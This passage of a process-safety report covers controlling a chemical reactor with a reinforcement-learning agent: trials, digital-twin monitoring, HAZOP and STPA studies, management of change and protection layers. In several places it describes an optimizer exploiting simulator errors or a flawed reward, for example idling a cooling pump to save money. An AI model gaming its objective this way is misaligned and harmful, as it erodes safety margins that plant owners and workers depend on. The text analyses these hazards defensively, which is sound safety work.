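| One a month | 37% | practically zero |
| One a year | 92% | 2% |
| One in 10 years | 99.2% | 67% |
| One in 100 years | 99.9% | 96% |
| One in 10,000 years | 99.999% | 99.96% |

Suppose the reactor's owner thinks a new agent is equally likely to cause one serious incident a year or one in 10,000 years. After a clean month, the probability that the agent is the safer kind rises from 50% to 52%. Four clean years would raise it to 98%, but would barely help the owner distinguish an agent that causes one incident in 100 years from one that causes one in 10,000.

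Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because operating conditions change with the seasons. The ENEOS agent's first run was in January and February. A trial of the reactor agent in those months could not include a high feed rate together with warm cooling water.

Near misses are more informative than accidents because there are more of them. If the agent causes one trip during a one-month trial, and the trip system fails one time in 1,000, then trips continuing at that rate would lead to an accident about every 80 years. A single trip gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but it is reason enough to stop the trial and find out why the trip happened.

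### Monitoring after launch

Because a trial isn't conclusive, engineers have to keep comparing the digital twin with the plant once the agent is running. Ma, Younis and colleagues (2023), in *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes*, automated this comparison at a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden. They had used the forge's twin, which simulates a furnace that heats steel bars, to train an agent that sets the heating power.

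One program for testing a digital twin takes a snapshot of the real furnace, recording its power settings, its temperatures, and the position and speed of the bars it heats. The program starts the twin from that snapshot, runs it until the bars should have reached their next recorded position, and compares the result with a second snapshot of the furnace. Each pair of snapshots provides one test, which the twin fails if its result differs from the second snapshot by more than a set threshold.

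The errors depended heavily on the sensor and the furnace's operating mode. At one sensor in the first heating zone, the twin's error was between −4 and 5 °C about 85% of the time in normal production, but only 65% of the time in holding mode, when the furnace keeps bars warm during a stoppage. At a sensor in the second zone, errors ranged from −70 to 30 °C in normal production and from −90 to 40 °C in holding mode. A single average over all sensors and modes would have hidden these differences. Ma and colleagues suggest several causes, including badly calibrated sensors, the twin's omission of heat conduction inside the bars, and changes in power between two snapshots. Because the power changes are a flaw in the test rather than in the twin, engineers need to diagnose an alarm before they adjust the model.

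An alarm on single readings is slow to detect a modest change. Suppose the engineers have corrected the reactor's twin for the recipe in use, and the daily gap between the measured and predicted peaks now varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Then the cooling jacket fouls and the true peak rises by 1.5 °C, which uses up nearly all of the 1.6 °C margin that the plant keeps after measuring a recipe. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 3 °C, has a 7% chance of sounding on any given day, so it takes about two weeks on average. A ten-day average varies much less, so its three-standard-deviation alarm can be set at 0.95 °C and would sound after about a week.

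Regular recalibration can hide the same problem. If the software refits the twin to plant data every night, the gap returns to zero each morning while the fitted cooling capacity gradually falls from 100% to 80%. The engineers should therefore set alarms on the fitted parameters too. Refitting would also hide a drifting temperature sensor, so they still need the second measurement, of the heat carried off by the cooling water.

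The owner should decide before launch what will end the agent's control, because a plant that is earning extra money will find reasons to continue. In the cooling trials, control went back to the old controller automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the agent off, and only a person could switch it on again. For the reactor, the criteria might be:

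- a measured peak above 180 °C, or any trip;
- a ten-day average error above 0.95 °C that nobody has explained;
- cooling water warmer than in any of the trials;
- a failed or disputed temperature sensor.

Withdrawing the agent doesn't undo what it has done. The cooling team excluded the two hours after each handover from its analysis so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. A reactor agent could hand over a vessel at 178 °C with a feed rate the operators have never used, so they should practise taking over from those conditions before the agent is allowed to reach them.

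## What does a HAZOP of an optimizing agent look like?

Tests show how an agent behaves only in conditions somebody thought to try. Process plants use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to decide which conditions to worry about. A team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from its intended behaviour. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. *HAZOP*, by Pasman and Rogers, describes it as a cornerstone of the hazard analyses that safety rules in the United States and Europe require.

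### Guide words

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the procedure in its standard IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team of specialists divides the plant into *nodes*, such as a vessel or a length of pipe. For each node, the team writes down the *design intent*, meaning how the designers want it to behave, in terms of parameters such as flow and temperature. (The standard uses the words "part" and "property" for node and parameter.)

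The team then combines each parameter with a list of *guide words*: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. The guide words early, late, before and after cover timing and order. Each meaningful combination, such as "more temperature", is a deviation. The team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards already exist, and recommends an action if those safeguards seem too weak. The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature".

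Under the IEC standard, a node can also be a signal in a control system, and the material passing through it can be data or software. A team can therefore apply the ordinary method to an agent, but the preparation is harder. The standard warns that a study is only as good as the design description it starts from. A pipe can be described with a drawing, but no drawing shows what a neural-network policy will do. The team therefore needs the formula for the objective, the permitted range of each set point, the conditions that the digital twin's data cover, and someone who can run the agent on the twin during the meeting.

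The standard also notes that most written design intents describe only normal operation. An agent's design intent should state when the agent must be switched off.

### A study of the reactor agent

For this study, suppose the owners of the invented reactor let the agent decide whether one or two cooling-water pumps run, as well as choosing the feed rate and the temperature. The objective charges for the pumps' electricity. The team treats the agent as four nodes and writes a design intent for each:

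- **Measurements:** the agent receives the true state of the reactor, no more than a minute old.
- **Predictions:** the twin predicts the peak temperature for any settings the agent may choose, and its errors have a standard deviation of 4 °C.
- **Objective:** a higher score always means a better result for the owners.
- **Set points:** the agent sends settings that suit the reactor's current operating mode, and only during normal production.

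The study might produce these rows, among many others:

| Node and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions: less heat release, so more temperature | The twin uses laboratory tests on one supplier's feed | The agent picks settings that run too hot | Back-off; trip at 190 °C | Test every supplier's feed |
| Objective: less cooling | Pumping costs money, and spare cooling earns nothing | One pump runs, with little reserve for an upset | Operators can start the other pump | Set a minimum cooling reserve that the agent can't change |
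| Measurements: late temperature | A network fault repeats an old reading | The agent keeps raising the feed while the vessel heats up | Basic controllers; trip | Time-stamp readings and withdraw the agent if they are stale |
| Measurements: less temperature than the true value | Cold feed flows past the sensor | The sensor reads 179 °C when the hottest part is at 187 °C | Trip, if its own sensor sits elsewhere | Compare with the heat carried off by the cooling water |
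| Set points: other than the intended mode | The agent stays active during a start-up | Feed collects unreacted in a cool vessel, then reacts all at once | Written start-up procedure | Block the agent's set points outside normal production |
| Set points: more feed before more cooling | The twin assumes that cooling responds instantly | The temperature overshoots after each increase | Basic controllers; trip | Limit how fast the feed can rise |
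| Objective: part of the costs | The score omits catalyst wear | The catalyst lasts 300 days instead of 600 | None | Charge for wear |
| Objective: reverse penalty | A programmer adds the penalty instead of subtracting it | The agent seeks temperatures above 180 °C | Trip | Check that a known bad run scores below a good one |

The late reading matters more for an agent that takes repeated steps. If the agent acts every 15 minutes and a reading stays frozen for an hour, the agent can raise the feed by 2% four times, or about 8% in all, before the reading shows any effect. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026) that an action can be correct in principle and still be unsafe because the data behind it are stale or the plant is in a different operating mode. Koelemij also warns that a sequence of actions can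 be unacceptable even when each action is acceptable alone.

The row on heat release shows how a team turns a guide word into a task for someone. The team applies "less" to the twin's predicted heat release and asks what could make the figure too low. The plant's chemist remembers that the figure comes from tests on one supplier's feed, and that the plant has since started buying from another. Suppose the new feed is more reactive and raises the peak temperature by 8 °C.

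With the full 13.1 °C back-off, the best-looking of 100 recipes has a true peak of 176.9 °C on average. The new feed would raise that to about 185 °C, which is above the operating limit but too low to trigger the trip. The back-off doesn't cover the extra heat, because engineers calculated it from the twin's errors on the old feed. The rule that withdraws the agent when the measured peak passes 180 °C should work, but it depends on a temperature sensor whose reading cold feed can distort.

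The team therefore recommends two actions. The chemist will measure the heat release of the new feed, and until the twin includes the result, the agent will stay off whenever the plant uses that feed. The control engineer will add an alarm that sounds when the cooling water carries off 5% more heat than the twin predicts. The recorder writes down each action with a name and a date. The IEC standard treats these actions as recommendations, which the people responsible for the design still have to consider. Deciding whether the safeguards are strong enough takes a separate calculation of how often the sequence might occur.

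### A state that no operator would choose

A HAZOP looks for departures from the design intent, so a team can miss a dangerous state in which every reading is normal. For an optimizing agent, the team should also ask which states within the permitted limits the agent would choose but no operator would.

The agent could run the reactor at full production on one pump. Suppose the reaction releases 710 kilowatts (kW) of heat. The jacket can remove up to 1,000 kW with both pumps running and 750 kW with one. Stopping the second pump saves $30 a day in electricity. The peak temperature stays at 178 °C and no alarm sounds, but the spare cooling falls from 290 kW to 40 kW.

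If a change in the feed then raises the heat release by 10%, to 781 kW, the jacket's cooling falls 31 kW short. In a vessel holding 5 tonnes of a typical organic liquid, that surplus heat raises the temperature by about 11 °C an hour at first, and faster as the reaction speeds up. The vessel would reach the trip point within about an hour, and operators could start the second pump before then unless it had seized after months of standing idle.

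Most operators would gladly pay $30 a day to avoid this. The agent will spend the money only if its training included such upsets and penalized them heavily enough. A HAZOP team using the guide words would find the problem if the design intent specified a minimum cooling reserve, but as the cooling trials showed, people rarely write down a rule that nobody has wanted to break.

### Combinations, and using an optimizer to find them

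Both the agent's preferred states and the worst accidents tend to involve several deviations at once. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says HAZOP is weak at handling multiple, compound and repeated deviations, as well as hazards from chemical reactivity. For teams dividing a plant into nodes, Primatech recommends adding *global nodes* that cover the whole process, so that the team also considers events that affect many nodes together, such as a power failure.

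The number of combinations grows too quickly for a team to discuss them all. If the reactor has 12 variables that can each be too high or too low, there are 24 single deviations, 264 pairs and 1,760 triples. At five minutes each, the single deviations take two hours, the pairs take 22 hours and the triples take almost 150. Pasman and Rogers report that the recommended session is half a day because teams get tired, so the triples alone would fill about 37 sessions.

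A computer can simulate deviations much faster. *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management*, by Ziani, Hassall and colleagues, describes a study that simulated 37,170 deviations at a polystyrene plant. About 45% of single failures had severe consequences, compared with 73% of double failures and 93% of triple failures. Much of this increase would be expected even if the failures didn't interact. If each failure independently had a 45% chance of being severe, at least one of two would be severe 70% of the time, and at least one of three 83%. The rest of the increase, which is larger for triple failures, suggests that some failures were severe only in combination.

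An optimizer can search such combinations without trying them all, so engineers can use the trained agent to prepare for a HAZOP. They run it on the twin under many prices, seasons and feed qualities, and group the states it settles in. For each group, they give the team the settings, the limits the agent is pushing the plant toward and the closest conditions in the plant's records. The team starts with the states furthest from those records. The one-pump state would probably appear on this list even if nobody had thought of it.

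Engineers can also reuse the worst-case search from the policy's tests, then remove the faults one at a time to see which ones matter. Suppose the search reaches 194 °C with warm cooling water, an idle pump, a more reactive feed and a slightly slow valve. If repairing the valve lowers the peak by only 1 °C, but removing any of the other three faults keeps it below 180 °C, the team has a three-cause scenario to discuss. Engineers could also search for the largest gap between the hottest point in the vessel and the sensor's reading. If the twin simulates the temperature throughout the vessel, this search should find the high flow of cold feed past the sensor.

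These searches will produce false alarms, because they exploit the twin's errors too. As a guide to how many to expect, Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from HAZID, an early program for automating HAZOPs, were correct and useful, though the developers of other systems claim much better results. The chemist in the room may also know about a side reaction that the twin leaves out, so the team should treat the results as a starting point for discussion.

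### Starting from the agent's actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is another way to analyze the same reactor. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it on the principle that accidents result from inadequate control as well as broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, diagram who or what controls what, and look for *unsafe control actions*. They then work out how each one could happen.

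*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI. It describes a controller, which can also be a person or an organization, as having a control algorithm that determines its decisions and a process model that represents what it controls. For the reactor agent, the algorithm is the policy, and the twin is the closest thing to a process model. The policy may run without the twin after training, but it still reflects the twin's errors.

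An action can be unsafe in four ways, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains: a controller can fail to take it when needed, take it in the wrong context, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. STPA doesn't normally ask whether the controller would benefit, but for an optimizing agent it is worth adding a column for that. The table applies this to one action, lowering the feed rate:

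| How it is unsafe | Example | Does the objective reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent leaves the feed high when the jacket has fouled | Yes, the plant makes more product |
| Taken in the wrong context | The agent cuts cold feed sharply while a lot of unreacted material is in the vessel, and the temperature rises | No, the plant makes less product |
| Taken too late | The agent waits until the peak has passed 180 °C | Yes, unless the penalty is large enough |
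| Stopped too soon | The agent restores the feed before the unreacted material has gone | Yes, production recovers sooner |

The agent might cut the feed in the wrong context by mistake, but training would push it towards the other three actions if the twin or the objective left out their harmful effects. Analysts should examine those three first.

A HAZOP team starts from "more temperature" and works back to the agent as one possible cause, while an STPA team starts from the agent's action and looks for contexts that make it dangerous. STPA can therefore find hazards in which nothing has failed. Pasman and Rogers credit Leveson's approach with uncovering faulty interactions between components that all work correctly. The one-pump state fits that description, and STPA would record it as "the agent stops the second pump when heat release is high". Like HAZOP, STPA relies on the analysts' imagination,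 because they still have to think of high heat release as a context that matters.

STPA can also cover the people who build the agent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats data scientists' changes to a language model as control actions that can be unsafe. In the reactor's case, an unsafe control action might be an engineer releasing a policy trained on a twin whose cooling jacket is always clean. Such analyses seem to be uncommon. The 2023 survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* found that most studies consider only how a system operates after deployment.

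### What published studies have found

Published hazard analyses of learning agents at process plants are hard to find. The closest detailed example concerns a simulated drone that learned by reinforcement learning to carry a package through a forest. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divided its mission into phases and listed the unsafe control actions for avoiding obstacles, such as steering away too late or not sharply enough. They then tested the agent in stronger winds and around more trees:

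| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 metres per second | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 metres per second | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

The main cause of failure was steering with the wrong force, and an ordinary wind test would have shown the same drop in success. The hazard analysis contributed more in the calm flights around one tree, all of which succeeded. The analysis had set a minimum distance of 25 cm from any obstacle, and the drone came closer than that even on flights that reached the target, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

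Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the breached distance limit. The calm test also included only 20 flights, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The researchers changed the reward to penalize flying too close and added training in wind, but didn't report the results. They acknowledge that the analysis assumes an accurate simulator and can't guarantee finding every hazard.

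They also distinguish their method from the similarly named STPA-RL (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024), which uses reinforcement learning to search for scenarios that lead to losses. The reactor's engineers could use an optimizer in much the same way to prepare for a HAZOP.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applied a modified HAZOP to an underwater robot that docks by itself. It covered the robot as a whole, the process of developing its machine-learning software and the inside of the neural network. Some guide words were redefined, so that "less" meant too little data, for example. The analysis of the whole robot found that a missing camera signal could send it off course, and the paper suggested an acoustic guidance system as a backup. The analysis of the development process found that people could mislabel training images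 and make the robot's vision inaccurate.

Qi and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the conventional method obsolete. That seems too strong, since the team found useful problems in the reactor agent by applying the ordinary guide words to data and objectives. The robot used reinforcement learning to plan its movements, but their published analysis covers only its vision, so it shows how a learning system can misread its surroundings but not what an optimizer might seek out.

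STPA has a longer record with conventional automation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has applied it to a reactor's trip system. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* examined the automatic control of molten steel level in a steelworks mould, and identified slow actuators and inaccurate sensors as well as unsafe control actions. Neither controller learns, but an agent that sent set points to either system would inherit the same weaknesses.

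### AI that writes hazard studies

Much of the recent work on AI and HAZOP is about using AI to carry out HAZOPs on any kind of plant. A webinar by the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC) presents generative AI as a tool for reading plant drawings and marking out nodes, and excludes machine learning for process control from its scope. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT models to perform STPA on a car's emergency braking and a nuclear plant's protection system. Ziani and colleagues report that automated tools shorten HAZOPs by 30%.

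Such tools could also help with the study of an agent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions, and leaves it to practitioners to review the results and decide what to change. A model could draft a thousand rows for the reactor overnight. But Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when HAZOP began, warned in 1997 that an automated study can miss a hazard that is not on any drawing but that someone on the team knows about. At the reactor, for example, an operator might remember that the second cooling pump often fails to start.

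## Which updates to a model or agent need a management-of-change review?

A hazard study covers the plant and the agent as they were when the team met. If engineers later retrain the agent, or the plant changes feed suppliers, some of the team's conclusions may no longer hold. Process plants deal with this through *management of change*, the formal review and approval of a modification before anyone makes it.

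### What the US rule requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires management of change under 29 CFR 1910.119. The rule applies to processes with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. The hypothetical reactor holds 5 tonnes of an organic liquid, so the rule would cover it if the liquid's flashpoint is below 37.8 °C.

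Paragraph (l), in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any change, the employer must address:

- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes needed in the operating procedures;
- how long it will last;
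- who has to authorize it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. The rule exempts a *replacement in kind*, defined as one that "satisfies the design specification", so swapping a worn valve for an identical one needs no review.

A separate *pre-startup safety review* is required when a modification changes the plant's written safety information, such as its safe temperature limits. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate, the workers are trained and the management-of-change requirements have been met.

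As of August 2026, paragraph (l) doesn't mention software or AI. In 2014 a commenter named Hardy urged OSHA to write software into the rule, including its management-of-change requirements (Chemical Facility Security News, 2014). The closest official guidance, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, counts "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as equipment changes. It also covers changes in operating conditions to improve yield, which an optimizing agent is designed to make. But the guidance creates no legal duties, and its section on change doesn't discuss retraining.

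A change in staffing can also count. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's head of enforcement, addresses how paragraph (l) applies to changes in organization and staffing. Training material in OSHA's *MOC System Design* lists a cut in the number of operators on a shift as one such change. An owner who installs an agent and then halves the control-room crew should review both changes.

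### Flixborough, 1974

The chemical works at Flixborough in England made an ingredient of nylon. Hot cyclohexane, which is about as dangerous as petrol, flowed under pressure through six reactors in a row. On 27 March 1974, workers found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack that turned out to be about 1.8 metres long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove that reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant.

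According to the official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), nobody at the meeting saw the pipe as more than a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to insist on a proper design. Staff checked that a straight pipe would carry the flow and withstand the pressure. But the two reactors stood at different heights, so the real pipe had bends, and it hung between two flexible bellows. The pressure pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to make the pipe buckle. Nobody calculated this force or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

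The plant ran with the pipe for almost two months. On 1 June the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes calculations that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, while the plant's relief valves opened only at 11 bar. Nobody had changed the relief valves, but with the new pipe in place they would open too late to protect that part of the plant. Two months of running at normal pressure had not revealed the problem.

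The inquiry found that the people involved had overlooked the danger because they wanted to resume production, and that nobody had knowingly taken a risk. It recommended that companies design, build and test every modification to the same standard as the original plant. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024) writes that the idea of managing change was not widely appreciated in 1974.

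### Bayer CropScience, 2008

By 2008 the US rule was 16 years old, and Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a management-of-change programme. Bayer used the programme when it replaced a corroded vessel, and installed a new control system during the same shutdown. On 28 August, while the unit was restarting, the new vessel exploded and killed two workers.

The vessel used hot solvent to break down waste containing the insecticide methomyl. According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators were supposed to partly fill it with clean solvent, heat the solvent to about 135 °C and then add the waste slowly, so that the methomyl decomposed as fast as it arrived. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

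Some operators habitually bypassed the temperature interlock because the heater had trouble reaching the required temperature. They would start the feed about five degrees below it and let the heat of the reaction make up the difference. This time they bypassed the interlock with the vessel nearly empty and unheated, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed as well. Problems upstream had also made the waste up to twice as concentrated as usual. Methomyl built up for hours before it began to decompose out of control. The relief system couldn't handle the reaction, because its designers had assumed that the interlocks would be working.

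The pre-startup review should have caught much of this. The reviewers ticked "yes" to confirm that the operating procedures covered the change, although nobody had finished updating the procedures for the new control system. Some quantities now appeared in different units, so operators stuck conversion charts to the console. Managers had decided against full training because the operators already used the new system on a neighbouring unit. An owner who copies an approved agent from one reactor to another could make the same mistake.

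Engineers had not tested all the new controls either. Bayer later found a programming error that stopped the vessel's circulation when the system switched from heating to cooling, though the CSB concluded that this did not cause the explosion. The CSB said when it announced its report that the startup had begun before the safety review and computer calibration were complete, because of pressure to resume production.

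### Is a retrained agent a replacement in kind?

It is safer for a chemical plant to treat new weights, the numbers inside a neural network, as a new model than as a replacement in kind. A company might argue that weights from the same training process are a replacement in kind because the new agent reads the same sensors and adjusts the same set points. But while a valve's specification covers what matters about the valve, such as its size, material and pressure rating, an agent's might list only its inputs, outputs and training program. Two agents that meet that specification could run the reactor very differently. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* also treats any update to a model's weights as functionally a new model, even if the version number stays the same.

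Even an update that makes the digital twin more accurate can be dangerous. Suppose the agent has chosen the best-looking of 100 recipes, and engineers have measured its true peak, corrected the twin for that recipe and reduced the margin to 1.6 °C. If they then retrain the agent on the corrected twin, the current recipe no longer looks unusually cool, so the agent switches to the recipe with the next-largest underestimate. If the recipes' true peaks are equal and the twin's errors are independent, as before, that underestimate averages about 8.6 °C. With a margin of 1.6 °C, the new recipe's true peak would average 187 °C. The small margin was safe only for the measured recipe, so the engineers have to restore the full 13.1 °C margin until they have measured the new one.

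### Seven changes to the reactor

Only the second column of the table below describes the law or OSHA's guidance. The other columns are recommendations, because the rule leaves it to the employer to decide what evidence is needed, who approves the change and how to reverse it. "Probably" means the change resembles a computer program revision, which OSHA's guidance includes but the rule doesn't mention.

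| Change | Does the rule cover it? | Hazard | Evidence required | Approver | Rollback plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same training process | Probably | The agent picks a recipe nobody has measured | The original tests, and a comparison with the old agent's settings | Process and control engineers | Restore the old weights |
| Recalibrated twin | Probably, if the agent uses it or trains on it | Correcting one error sends the agent to another | Errors on new plant data, including settings that agents chose | Process engineer | Restore the old twin and its agent |
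| Altered reward | Probably | Breaking a limit becomes profitable | Known bad runs score below good ones at any likely price | Operations and safety managers | Restore the old reward and weights |
| Wider action limits | Yes, if they exceed the plant's established limits; otherwise unclear | The agent acts faster than the cooling can respond | Updated HAZOP and a search for the worst conditions | Operations, maintenance and safety managers | Restore the old limits outside the agent |
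| Replaced sensor | Yes, unless it meets the old specification | A shifted reading moves the true temperature | Comparison with a second measurement | Instrument engineer | Conventional control until the readings agree |
| New feedstock | Yes | The reaction gives off more heat | Laboratory test of heat release | Chemist and safety manager | Return to the old feed |
| Physical modification | Yes, unless it is in kind | The twin describes the old plant | Pre-startup review, then measurements without the agent | Operations, maintenance and safety managers | Conventional control, because the old agent may not suit the new plant |

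A reward can change without anyone editing its formula. If software updates the product's price every night and the agent retrains on it, a price rise can make the existing penalty for exceeding 180 °C too small to deter the agent. The reviewers should approve the reward for a stated range of prices, and the agent should switch off if the price leaves that range.

Small changes to action limits can matter just as much. When a reading froze for an hour in the hazard study's example, steps of 2% raised the feed by about 8% before the reading showed any effect, and steps of 5% would have raised it by about 22%.

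Replacing a sensor can change how hot the agent runs the vessel even when the replacement is exempt from review. Suppose the specification allows an error of 2 °C either way, the old sensor was accurate and the new one reads 2 °C low. The new sensor counts as a replacement in kind, but the agent heats the vessel until the reading is back at 178.4 °C, which puts the true peak at 180.4 °C. If the sensor is part of the trip, ANSI/ISA-84.00.01 also applies. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that this standard requires documented review and approval of any change to such a system that isn't like for like.

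OSHA's guidance suggests that an authorized person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex one, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The people who approved the pipe at Flixborough were experienced, but mostly in the wrong branch of engineering. A data scientist who approves new weights alone is in a similar position, as is a process engineer who has never seen a policy exploit a simulator, so the two should review the agent together.

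Engineers should store the weights, digital twin, reward, sensor scaling and limits as one package so that they can roll back an update. Restoring the old weights with the new sensor scaling could create an untested combination. The plant should return to conventional control before the old agent is restarted, because that agent may never have encountered the conditions the new one leaves behind.

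New weights alone may not trigger the legal pre-startup review, because they don't necessarily change the plant's written safety information. Engineers can install them in seconds while the reactor is running, without a shutdown that would give people time to check. The owner should still require someone to confirm briefly that the installed version is the approved one, no interlock is still bypassed, the screens use the units operators expect, and the shift has practised taking over.

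### Agents that retrain every day

Some agents retrain too often for people to review every version. The cooling agent that DeepMind and Google tested, for example, kept learning from its own operation. If the reactor agent retrained every night and each review took three people two days, the reviews would take about 2,190 person-days a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs.

The simplest solution is to freeze the agent and release a new version once or twice a year. Engineers then know that the running agent is the one they tested, and operators can learn how it behaves. The drawback is that the plant keeps changing as its pipes foul and its catalyst ages.

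Another option is for reviewers to approve an *envelope* of permitted changes in advance, and for software to test each night's candidate against it. For the reactor, a candidate might have to meet these conditions:

- it uses only recipes whose peaks the plant has measured;
- in 1,000 recorded situations, it never sets the temperature more than 0.5 °C above the last version that people reviewed;
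- it cuts the feed correctly in a set of simulated pump failures.

OSHA's guidance is a partial precedent for this, since it lets operators adjust the process within established limits and requires a review only when they want to exceed them. Applying this to retrained software is an interpretation, so the owner should justify it in the review that approves the envelope.

If a candidate fails, the previous agent should stay in place until the next night. The software must not keep retraining until something passes. Suppose the tests miss one dangerous candidate in 100, and a faulty batch of data makes every candidate dangerous. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous candidate passes is 1% with one attempt and 18% with 20.

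The fixed reference version matters too, because if the software compared each candidate only with the previous night's agent and allowed a rise of 0.1 °C, the temperature setting could rise by 9 °C in 90 nights without breaking the rule. Process engineers call this *creeping change*. At Institute, starting the feed a few degrees early had become normal for some operators. At Flixborough, the crack in the fifth reactor also began with a small workaround. Staff had used cooling water to dilute small leaks, and nitrate in the water had corroded the steel.

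A periodic review can catch creeping change by comparing the current agent with the last version people approved. The US rule requires employers to certify their operating procedures every year and to update the hazard analysis at least every five years. An agent that retrains nightly would go through more than 1,800 versions in five years, so a review every three months would be more sensible. Reviewers would look at how far the settings have moved, which candidates failed and how often operators intervened. ISACA's *Effective Change Management to Mitigate AI Risks* warns that a model may behave differently after retraining without clear documentation, so reviewers would need good records.

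These methods work best in combination. For a reactor that can overheat on its own, the owner could freeze the policy's weights but give it a nightly estimate of the jacket's cooling capacity. If engineers have trained and tested the policy for capacities from 80% to 100%, it can adapt to fouling within that range without new weights. Below 80%, the policy would switch off. A quarterly review would check whether the estimates still match the plant.

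### Does heavy review leave outdated models running?

Slow approval can itself be a hazard, because the old model stays in use while its replacement waits. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists process models that drift over time, along with bypasses of safety processes, among the significant risks of using AI in industrial control. A burdensome review could encourage both, since it delays updates and people under pressure to produce tend to find ways around slow procedures.

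Suppose the reactor's jacket fouls as in the earlier monitoring example, raising the true peak temperature by 1.5 °C. Engineers have a corrected agent ready, but the review will take a month. If the old agent keeps running unchanged, the plant will operate with almost no margin during that month.

Operators can, however, lower the temperature by 1.5 °C the same day instead of choosing between an outdated agent and an unreviewed one. This costs $1,500 a day, or $45,000 for the month, which is small compared with the cost of an accident but a good reason to give the review enough staff to finish sooner.

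The owner should have the fallback settings reviewed before the agent launches, because running cooler isn't always safer. The vessel at Institute became dangerous partly because it was too cold for the methomyl to decompose as it arrived. A large, hurried cut in the reactor's temperature could likewise let unreacted feed build up. If tested fallback settings were already approved, operators could switch to them at once while the new agent is reviewed.

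## What should stand between the agent and the equipment?

No test or hazard study covers every condition, so even an approved agent will sometimes make a bad choice. Process plants prepare for this with a series of barriers, called *protection layers*, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. But layers that share a sensor, a model or a piece of software can fail together, so six of them may protect the plant little better than one.

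| Layer | What it does at the reactor | What it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on set points | Keeps each setting and its rate of change within a fixed range | Software, if the limits are part of the agent's program |
| Action checker | Rejects or replaces actions that look unsafe | Digital twin, sensors and software |
| Fallback | Returns the plant to conventional control | Sensors and valves |
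| Operators | Notice trouble and intervene | Sensors and screens |
| Safety instrumented system | Stops the feed at 190 °C | Sensor location, and the chemistry data behind the trip setting |
| Physical relief | Releases pressure before the vessel bursts | Assumptions about how the plant runs |

### Limits on the agent's settings

The control system can check every set point the agent sends against fixed limits on its value and rate of change, and change any that break them to the nearest permitted value. The check doesn't use a model, so errors in the twin can't affect it. Engineers should program the limits in the control system, where an update to the agent can't alter them.

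In the hazard study's example of a frozen reading, the agent raised the feed by about 8% in an hour. If each extra 1% of feed eventually raises the peak by 0.5 °C, a vessel at 178 °C would reach about 182 °C. Limiting feed increases to 2% an hour would keep that hour's rise to 1 °C, for a peak of 179 °C.

Fixed limits apply to each setting separately, so they can permit a dangerous combination, such as a high feed rate with warm cooling water. They also have to be stricter for an agent than for a person. Operators might run at a limit for an hour a month, but an optimizer will stay there if doing so raises its score, so engineers should set limits at which the plant can run indefinitely.

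A rate limit can delay a necessary move in an emergency. Allowing fast moves only in the safe direction doesn't fully solve this, because the safe direction depends on the state of the vessel. A fast cut in the feed usually helps, but if the feed is cold and the vessel holds a lot of unreacted material, the cut can raise the temperature. Emergency moves are better left to the trip and to fallback settings that engineers have tested.

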